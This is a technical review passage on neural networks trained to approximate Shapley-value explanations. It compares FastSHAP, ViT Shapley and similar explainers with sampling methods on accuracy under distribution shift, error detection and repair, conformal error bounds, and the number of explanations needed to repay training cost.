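| Abalone | 0.810 | 0.857 | 0.861 | 0.803 |
| Higgs | 0.678 | 0.720 | 0.721 | 0.580 |
| Electricity | 0.625 | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.655 |
| Churn | 0.311 | 0.404 | 0.534 | 0.462 |
| PC2 | 0.299 | 0.430 | 0.588 | 0.565 |
| MC1 | 0.198 | 0.208 | 0.723 | 0.692 |

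On MC1, training on converged labels with squared error barely helped, but switching to cosine similarity raised the correlation from 0.208 to 0.723. Squared error probably did poorly because a few inputs with large attributions dominate it, as they did with Banzhaf values.

Alkhatib and Boström illustrate the problem with true values of (0.15, 0.2, 0.1). The estimate (0.01, −0.01, 0) is closer to these in Euclidean distance than (0.3, 0.45, 0.2) is, but only the second estimate ranks the features correctly. Cosine similarity has the opposite weakness, because the network never learns how large the attributions should be. Rescaling them to the correct total would help, except when positive and negative attributions nearly cancel.

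### Fewer training inputs from the same distribution

Cutting FF-SHAP's training data to 15% lowered its rank correlation by between 0.02 and 0.14 across the ten data sets, with the largest drop on Higgs. With this reduced data, FF-SHAP was not significantly different from FastSHAP trained on the full training set. However, the comparison counts training inputs, not computation, and each converged label takes many model evaluations. It also doesn't show how FastSHAP performs with less data, since FastSHAP was always trained on the full set.

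Jethani and colleagues trained FastSHAP on smaller portions of the ImageNette training set. With 25% of the set, or about 2,400 photographs, FastSHAP still beat most of the other methods on the inclusion and exclusion metrics. With 10%, it remained competitive. These metrics use only the ranking of the attributions, so the attribution values could have become much less accurate without changing the scores.

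For text, Yang and colleagues found that about 5,000 labelled reviews, a quarter of the training set, were enough for good performance. But in their stability test, explainers trained on different random tenths of the data had a rank correlation of only 0.40 with one another. The choice of training reviews therefore partly determines which reviews get a poor explanation.

All these experiments, and the one in *Stochastic Amortization*, use test inputs from the same source as the training inputs. In *Stochastic Amortization*, the networks were about as accurate on unseen ImageNette photographs as on their training photographs. The results are good evidence that explainers generalize to new inputs of a familiar kind, but inputs from a different camera, hospital or year are a harder test.

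### Why the optimality proof doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs

FastSHAP's optimality proof covers only the training distribution, and a simple example shows how badly an optimal explainer can do outside it.

Suppose a target model returns its first input and ignores its second. The baseline is zero, and the two inputs are always equal in the training data. One explainer returns $(x_1, 0)$, which is correct, and another returns $(x_2, 0)$. They agree on every training input, so both reach the lowest possible loss. For a new input of (0.2, 0.9), the correct attributions are (0.2, 0), but the second explainer returns (0.9, 0). Efficiency normalization changes this to (0.55, −0.35), which has the correct sum, but each attribution is off by 0.35. Sampling avoids the error because it runs the target model on the new input.

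When a surrogate supplies the value function, sampling offers less protection, because the surrogate was also trained on the old distribution. With conditional removal, the correct values can change even when the model and the input stay the same. In the credit example, 90% of homeowners had a high income, and an applicant with both received 0.3 for income and 0.2 for home ownership. If that share falls to 60% and everything else stays the same, the correct values become 0.45 and 0.05, because home ownership now carries less information about income. An explainer trained on the earlier applicants would keep returning 0.3 and 0.2.

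Updating the target model more obviously makes the explainer out of date, but the problem can still be hard to notice. After Frye and colleagues fine-tuned a census network, it made almost the same predictions, but its marginal Shapley values for sex fell to zero. An explainer trained on the original network's marginal values would still give sex its old values. Checking that the attributions sum to the prediction would probably not reveal the error. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a new set of labels for every model it explains. Beechey and Şimşek had to keep training their explainer alongside a reinforcement-learning agent because the agent's policy keeps changing.

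### Tests under real shift

In the clearest test of distribution shift, Yang and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier and its explainer on Yelp reviews, then applied both to SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. The explainer's rank correlation with Shapley values estimated from 25 feature orderings was about 0.50, compared with 0.61 on Yelp. KernelSHAP with 100 subsets reached 0.46 and took 1.6 seconds per text, while the explainer took 0.017 seconds.

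The explainer's correlation fell from 0.61 on Yelp to 0.50 on SST-2, but it lost much more of its advantage over sampling. It beat KernelSHAP with 2,000 subsets on Yelp and was only slightly ahead of KernelSHAP with 100 on SST-2. Some of that loss is due to SST-2's shorter sentences, which have fewer tokens and take fewer subsets to explain. The difference in length also makes the two correlations hard to compare. Yang and colleagues suggest that the transfer may save users from training an explainer for each new domain, but they also advise against explaining out-of-domain predictions without verification, which seems the safer advice to follow.

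They also used attributions to adapt a classifier trained on MNLI to a different sentence-pair data set, MRPC. Accuracy was 68.0% with the explainer's attributions, 67.4% with KernelSHAP's, and 67.3% with one constant score for all tokens. They take this as a sign that the explainer is robust out of domain, but the gaps are so small that the test mostly suggests the attributions hardly mattered.

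Stiller and colleagues report that OperatorSHAP transfers across grid sizes without retraining. For the two-dimensional heat equation, the same explainer gave results comparable to RegressionMSR's on both 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 grids. This is useful, but a finer grid only measures the same kind of temperature pattern in more detail, and the heat equation is one of the easy, linear cases. Initial conditions unlike any in the training data would be a more demanding test.

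For FastSHAP, ViT Shapley and the image networks trained on noisy labels, the published comparisons with reference values use held-out inputs from the training data set. Tests on shifted data, such as X-rays from another hospital or a later year's bank customers, seem to be missing. Such tests would take little computation. The unbiased error estimate from two independent orderings works for inputs from any distribution and takes about 400 model evaluations for an image with 196 patches. The estimate is far too noisy to judge one image, but a few hundred images could show whether the average error has grown.

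### Finding and repairing bad explanations

*Selective Explanations* is a method for detecting poor explanations before anyone relies on them. Its opening example is a Yelp review that a classifier labelled negative. The reviewer found the pizza "not amazing on the cheese" but "better than most chain pizza". The reference values attribute the negative label to "not amazing". The explainer network instead attributed it to "Better than", with a squared error of 0.31. After the repair described below, the explanation included "not amazing" and the error fell to 0.07.

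The method needs an estimate of the explainer's error on each input, and the paper tests two. The first is the variation among the outputs of 20 explainers trained with different random seeds. The second comes from a small network trained to predict the squared difference between the explainer's output and a sampled estimate from 12 orderings.

Disagreement between seeds can reveal only errors that the 20 networks do not share. If all of them trained on the same biased labels, they would share the bias and barely disagree. The learned predictor's training targets include the noise in the sampled estimates, so it can give a high score to an input whose Shapley values are merely hard to estimate by sampling. It also trains on the same inputs as the explainer, whose errors may be smaller on those inputs than on new ones.

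The user then chooses a coverage, the share of inputs that keep the network's explanation. The method estimates the error for every input in a separate calibration set and sets the threshold so that this share of the estimates falls below it. New inputs whose estimated error is above the threshold go to repair.

The experiments used 4,000 examples from each of four data sets, half for training, a quarter for calibration and a quarter for testing. Toxigen is a collection of texts for detecting toxic language. The table gives average squared errors at a coverage of 50%. The last column is calculated from the other two.

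| Data set | All inputs | Half judged safest | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| News | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| Yelp | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Toxigen | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.057 |

Explanations judged risky had about eight times the error of those judged safe on Adult and Toxigen, but only 1.6 times on News. For the two text data sets, the learned predictor sorted inputs almost as well as an oracle with access to the true errors, so the high figure of 0.07 on Yelp is due more to the explainer's weakness than to the predictor's.

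The Yelp explainer in *Selective Explanations* was weak, with an average rank correlation of only about 0.2, compared with 0.61 in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments measured correlation against different references, but *Selective Explanations* also trained on 2,000 reviews instead of 20,000 and fitted only a linear layer to the text embeddings. A better explainer would have fewer large errors to detect.

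For some inputs, the explanation had a high squared error but a good rank correlation. A user who cares about the order of the features can train the error predictor on rank correlation instead of squared error.

*Selective Explanations* takes a weighted average of the network's output and a sampled estimate, which is usually better than using the sampled estimate alone. If each has a mean squared error of 0.04 and their errors are uncorrelated, their equal-weight average has a mean squared error of $\tfrac14(0.04 + 0.04) = 0.02$. The errors are uncorrelated when the sampler is unbiased, because its error on each input averages to zero whatever the network returns.

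If the network's squared error is $A$ and the sampler's is $V$, the best weighted average of their estimates gives the network a weight of $V/(A+V)$ and has an error of $AV/(A+V)$. With $A = 0.12$ and $V = 0.04$, the network's weight is 0.25 and the error is 0.03. This error is below both $A$ and $V$, and it shrinks towards zero as the sampler draws more samples.

$A$ and $V$ are unknown in practice for a given input, so the method sorts the calibration inputs into groups by estimated error and fits one weight per group, using a second sampled estimate as the target. The paper's theorem requires this second estimate to be close to the true values, but with plenty of calibration data, an independent, unbiased estimate is enough because its noise does not change which weight is best.

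Mixing the network's output with the sampled estimate mattered most where the samples were poor. On News, the repair used KernelSHAP with 32 subsets, too few to determine 58 attributions. Replacing the network's output with that estimate made the explanations worse on average, while mixing the two made them better. The same happened on Toxigen. On Yelp, repairing the riskiest 20% of reviews with 12 orderings raised the average rank correlation from about 0.2 to more than 0.3. For 100-token reviews, 12 orderings take about 1,200 model evaluations per repaired review, or about 240 per review when averaged over all reviews.

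*Selective Explanations* fits the threshold, the error predictor and the mixing weights on data from the original distribution, and tests them on the same kind of data. Each could fail under distribution shift. The error predictor is itself a network, and it isn't guaranteed to predict a high error for an input unlike its training data. Disagreement between 20 explainers may be a more reliable warning, because networks with different starting points often give different outputs on unfamiliar inputs, but they can also make the same mistake.

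Even if the method flags the right inputs, the weights it uses to combine the network's estimate with the sampled one may be wrong. Suppose it learned equal weights when both estimates had an error of 0.04, and the network's error then rises to 0.40. The combined estimate's error becomes 0.11, nearly three times that of the sampled estimate alone. After a known shift, it is safer to use sampling for every input until someone has recalibrated the weights.

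### Conformal bounds on the error

A threshold separates better explanations from worse ones but doesn't show how large the error in any of them could be. Conformal prediction can use past errors to put an interval around each predicted value. *Approximating Score-based Explanation Techniques Using Conformal Regression* (Alkhatib, Boström and colleagues, 2023) applies it to models that predict the TreeSHAP values of boosted-tree classifiers.

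An explainer's error on one feature can be measured on 99 calibration inputs with known Shapley values. If the 95th smallest absolute error is 0.03, then the exact value for a new input from the same distribution lies within 0.03 of the prediction with a probability of at least 95%. This guarantee holds however inaccurate the explainer is, but large errors make the intervals wide.

Alkhatib and colleagues compared a neural network explainer with a set of boosted-tree models, one for each feature, on 30 data sets. They measured the width of the intervals relative to the range of each feature's Shapley values. For the ten most important features, the network's intervals were wider on 29 of the 30 data sets. They covered 29% of the range on the Satellite data, compared with 2% for the trees, and 59% on Madelon, compared with 24%. Tree-based explainers can reproduce the jumps in a tree ensemble's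 Shapley values, which supports the idea that limited capacity causes much of the network's error here.

The 95% is an average over inputs, so the intervals could contain the exact value for 99% of common inputs but only 60% of the rare inputs that make up the other tenth. Widening the interval for difficult inputs should help. Alkhatib and colleagues tried several measures of difficulty, but none made the intervals significantly narrower on average. The version that searched for nearest neighbours took 16 seconds on 2,442 census records with the tree-based explainer, compared with about half a second for TreeSHAP.

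The guarantee also applies to each feature separately. With 20 features and independent errors, all 20 intervals would contain the exact values only 36% of the time. In *Estimating Quality of Approximated Shapley Values Using Conformal Prediction*, Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson (2024) address this by predicting how similar an entire approximate explanation is to the true one and putting a conformal interval around that prediction. A user can then reject an explanation whose guaranteed similarity is too low. They tested the method on 20 data sets and describe the intervals as tight.

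Both methods need accurate Shapley values for the calibration inputs and assume that new inputs come from the same distribution. If the distribution shifts, a 95% interval could contain the exact value far less than 95% of the time. The verified bounds of Boetius and colleagues hold for each input regardless of its distribution, so an attribution outside them is certainly wrong, but computing them is feasible only for small networks.

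A warning signal based on the target model might work better under shift. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) use the target model's epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little similar training data. Inputs with low uncertainty get an explanation that takes little compute, and the others get one that takes more. On four tabular data sets, with five model architectures and four explanation methods, explanations were much less stable where this uncertainty was high.

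An explainer network usually trains on the same inputs as its target model, so an input that is unfamiliar to one is probably unfamiliar to the other. High uncertainty in the target model may therefore be a sign that the explanation is wrong, but it doesn't measure the explainer's error. If the target model is updated and the explainer is not, the target model can be confident about inputs that the explainer now gets wrong.

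## Training cost and the number of explanations that repays it

An explainer network takes milliseconds per explanation, but only after hours or days of training. If training takes $T$, a sampler takes $c_s$ per explanation and the explainer takes $c_e$, the two approaches take the same total after

$$N^* = \frac{T}{c_s - c_e}$$

explanations. All three quantities need the same unit, such as GPU-minutes or model evaluations. The sampler should also be about as accurate as the explainer, because a sampler can always save time by being less accurate.

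### What training includes

Training the surrogate model can take about half of the total training time. In Jethani and colleagues' image experiments, it took 73 of FastSHAP's 146 training minutes on ImageNette and 362 of 694 on CIFAR-10, assuming the totals include it, as they seem to. Someone who estimates Shapley values by sampling with the same surrogate also has to train it, so its training time is left out of $T$ in that comparison.

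To train its explainer, ViT Shapley draws 32 subsets for each of 9,469 images on each of 100 passes, which requires about 30 million surrogate evaluations. Labelling the same images with 512 KernelSHAP samples each requires 4.8 million.

Stored labels also make tuning faster because any number of training runs can reuse them, whereas FastSHAP's loss requires evaluating the surrogate again for each new learning rate. With stored labels, each run of 50 passes takes as much computation as 1.7 million evaluations, all of it in the explainer.

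Checking the explainer can take more model evaluations than training it. The reference values for ViT Shapley covered only 100 images, but each image took 300,000 to 1.2 million evaluations, so the total was at least as large as for training. The reference values for the networks trained on noisy labels took 100 million evaluations. The unbiased error estimate from two random orderings would need only about 120,000 evaluations in total for 300 images, which is a good reason to use it.

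An update to the target model can make the explainer out of date, so $N^*$ has to be compared with the number of explanations needed before the next update, not over the product's lifetime. The break-even figures below leave out tuning and checking, so they are somewhat too low.

### FastSHAP's run times

Jethani and colleagues timed every method on one V100 GPU. FastSHAP explained 1,000 images in 0.04 minutes. On ImageNette, FastSHAP took 146.49 minutes to train, and KernelSHAP with a zero baseline took about 1.09 minutes per image (1,089.5 minutes for 1,000), so FastSHAP takes less total time after about 134 images. On CIFAR-10, training took 693.57 minutes and KernelSHAP took 0.454 minutes per image, so the threshold is about 1,530 images. The table shows the same calculation for the other methods.

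| Alternative to FastSHAP | Break-even on ImageNette | Break-even on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, zero baseline | 134 | 1,530 |
| KernelSHAP, same surrogate | 125 | 720 |
| DeepSHAP | 25,000 | 130,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 166,000 | 797,000 |
| Grad-CAM | 563,000 | 2.0 million |

CIFAR-10 has higher break-even counts mainly because its training set is larger. Training took between 0.8 and 0.9 seconds per training image on CIFAR-10 and slightly more on ImageNette. Training on a subset would lower the count but also reduce accuracy somewhat.

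Grad-CAM takes only 0.30 minutes per 1,000 ImageNette images, so speed alone is little reason to train an explainer to replace it. This comparison matters only to someone who would accept either kind of explanation, because Grad-CAM doesn't estimate Shapley values.

The KernelSHAP figures are rough. Jethani and colleagues ran it with the software's default settings, which for 196 regions probably means 2,440 evaluations per image. If so, each evaluation on ImageNette took about 27 milliseconds. The reference runs for ViT Shapley took about 6 milliseconds per evaluation, even with a larger network on a slower GPU, so the KernelSHAP runs probably used the hardware inefficiently. At 6 milliseconds per evaluation, the ImageNette break-even would be about 600 images instead of 134. KernelSHAP also took more than twice as long on ImageNette as on the other data set, and it isn't clear why, since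 the image size and architecture were the same.

The comparison also did not match the methods for accuracy. If FastSHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP at these settings, KernelSHAP would have needed more time to match it, so the true break-even number of explanations is lower. The opposite holds if FastSHAP was less accurate. We can't tell which is the case without reference values for these images.

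### ViT Shapley at matched accuracy

ViT Shapley allows a better comparison, because KernelSHAP with paired sampling needs about 40,000 evaluations per image to match it. Dividing the 30 million training evaluations by 40,000 gives a break-even point of about 750 images, or 8% of the training set. Plain KernelSHAP needs 120,000 evaluations per image, which lowers the break-even point to about 250 images. Including the explainer's own forward and backward passes raises both break-even points by roughly a tenth.

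The break-even number is similar when measured in GPU time. Covert and colleagues trained the ImageNette explainer in about 19 hours on two RTX 2080 Ti GPUs, or 38 GPU-hours. Sampling one explanation with 40,000 evaluations takes about four minutes, so training uses as much GPU time as sampling about 570 explanations.

The X-ray explainer took 60 hours to train because its training set had 33,071 images. If its explanations are also as accurate as sampling with 40,000 paired evaluations, it breaks even after about 2,600 scans. That accuracy is a guess, because the reference values cover only ImageNette. A hospital that explains 500 scans a month and updates its classifier every quarter would explain only 1,500 scans before having to retrain the explainer, so sampling would take less computation.

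Covert and colleagues also timed the faster alternatives. The last column divides the 19 hours of training by the time saved per image.

| Method | Milliseconds per ImageNette image, all ten classes | Images until ViT Shapley breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 10.1 | |
| Attention in the last layer | 6.8 | never |
| Grad-CAM | 276 | 257,000 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 1,551 | 44,000 |
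| RISE | 8,213 | 8,300 |

These timings favour ViT Shapley, which processed 16 images at once while Grad-CAM, relevance propagation and RISE processed one at a time. The break-even also depends on the number of classes, because Grad-CAM needs a separate backward pass for each class while the explainer returns all the classes together. If only the predicted class were explained, Grad-CAM would take about 28 milliseconds and the break-even would rise to nearly four million images.

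### Why OperatorSHAP and text explainers take longer to pay off

Stiller and colleagues report that OperatorSHAP breaks even after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the equation and the sampler. This range is more informative than the FastSHAP table because they counted model evaluations on grids with 256 features and tuned the samplers to an error similar to the explainer's.

Training accounts for most of the difference between OperatorSHAP's break-even point and ViT Shapley's. OperatorSHAP trains on 4,220 simulations for up to 300 passes. If each simulation gets its own 256 subsets per pass, training uses up to 324 million evaluations, about ten times as many as ViT Shapley. The reported break-even range then corresponds to samplers that need between about 900 and 30,000 evaluations per explanation. When a sampler converges quickly, the network saves few evaluations per explanation,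 so it takes more explanations to offset the training.

Stiller and colleagues concede that few people outside industry will need so many explanations without changing the model in between. They have in mind companies that monitor a deployed model continuously or attach an explanation to every prediction. Even there, integrated gradients can be a better choice when the model's gradients are available. Where that method matched OperatorSHAP's fit, it took only 1.5 to 1.9 times as long per explanation. OperatorSHAP then saves at most two or three forward passes per explanation, so it would take more than 100 million explanations to make up for the training.

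The text explainer that Yang and colleagues trained on Yelp reviews must produce many explanations before it saves computation, but for a different reason. Each of its 25,000 training labels used 25 random orderings, yet the network was only about as accurate as sampling three orderings per explanation. The labels alone therefore took as much sampling as computing about 208,000 explanations directly at the network's accuracy.

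### When the training inputs are the ones to explain

In the cases so far, nobody needed explanations for the training inputs, so the computation saved on later inputs had to offset all the computation used for training. But often someone wants to explain a fixed data set, such as every image in an archive, and the network can train on the same inputs it has to explain.

Covert and colleagues tested this case on ImageNette in their work on noisy labels, giving both approaches the same computation per image. Direct estimation used 2,440 KernelSHAP samples, the software's default for 196 features. Amortization used 2,257 samples to label each image and the remaining computation to train the explainer. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, and the explainer is slightly larger than the classifier, so training on an image once takes as much computation as 3.65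 classifier evaluations. Training on it 50 times takes as much as 183 evaluations, which is the difference between the two sample counts.

The data set ranged in size from 250 images to about 10,000. The network's predictions had a lower error than direct estimation at every size, and the advantage grew with the data set. At most sizes, the network also did better than direct estimation on images outside the training set.

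The result makes sense because training the network is the only extra computation, and it takes 7.5% of the budget. Explaining the archive requires sampling every image anyway. Using that 7.5% for more samples instead would lower KernelSHAP's squared error by about 7.5%. The network is worth training if it lowers the error by more than this, which it can do by averaging out noise across similar images.

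The formulas show the same thing. Suppose there are $N$ training inputs, each label takes $m$ evaluations, training takes the equivalent of $t$ evaluations per input, and a sampler needs $M$ evaluations to match the network. If the explainer's own run time is negligible, then:

- for new inputs, the break-even is $N(m+t)/M$ explanations
- for the training inputs themselves, the network wins whenever $m+t < M$

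In the second case, $N$ cancels from both sides. The size of the data set matters only because training on more inputs makes the network more accurate, which raises $M$.

With 512-sample labels on the full ImageNette training set, $m+t$ is about 695 and $M$ is about 20,000, so the network explains the training set with about 1/29 of the computation that equally accurate sampling would take. For new images, the same network breaks even after about 330 explanations. The figures of 250 images and 11,000 explanations are not directly comparable, because the first is the smallest data set that Covert and colleagues tried and the second is the number of new inputs needed to offset a fixed amount of training computation.

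However, the figure of 250 is probably too favourable. Covert and colleagues chose the best network using validation labels that took as many samples each as the training labels, but their accounting formula omits the validation labels. If they labelled all 1,962 validation images, this took about a fifth as much computation as labelling the full training set, but eight times as much as labelling 250 images. They write that the benefit remains after accounting for validation. That is plausible for the full data set, but with 250 images it would require a much smaller validation set.

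The threshold also differs between tasks. For data valuation, they recommend having more than about 1,000 examples.

### When to train and when to sample

For a few dozen explanations, sampling is almost always better. Even FastSHAP's most favourable break-even count was 125.

For a fixed archive of a thousand inputs or more, it makes sense to run an unbiased estimator briefly on every input and then train a network on the results. This carries little risk, because the sampled estimates can still be used if the network is inaccurate. Estimating the values a second time for a small set of held-out inputs is enough to check whether the network's average error is lower than that of the first estimates.

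For a stream of new inputs, the number of explanations needed to justify training depends on how hard the Shapley values are to estimate by sampling. With a vision transformer and 196 patches, a few hundred to a few thousand explanations per model version can be enough. With a smooth physical model, or labels that take as much compute as those for the Yelp explainer, it can take tens or hundreds of thousands. Before training, a short pilot can run the sampler on a few inputs with increasing budgets to find how many evaluations reach an acceptable error. That number can then be used in the formula.

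Speed or accuracy can matter more than the break-even count. At 6 milliseconds per evaluation, a sampler can make about 170 evaluations in a second, too few to complete one ordering of 196 patches. A service that has to show an explanation alongside each prediction may therefore need an explainer even if it never saves any computation overall. Conversely, someone who needs a more accurate explanation of a particular image than the network gives has to sample, even if the explainer passed the break-even count long ago.
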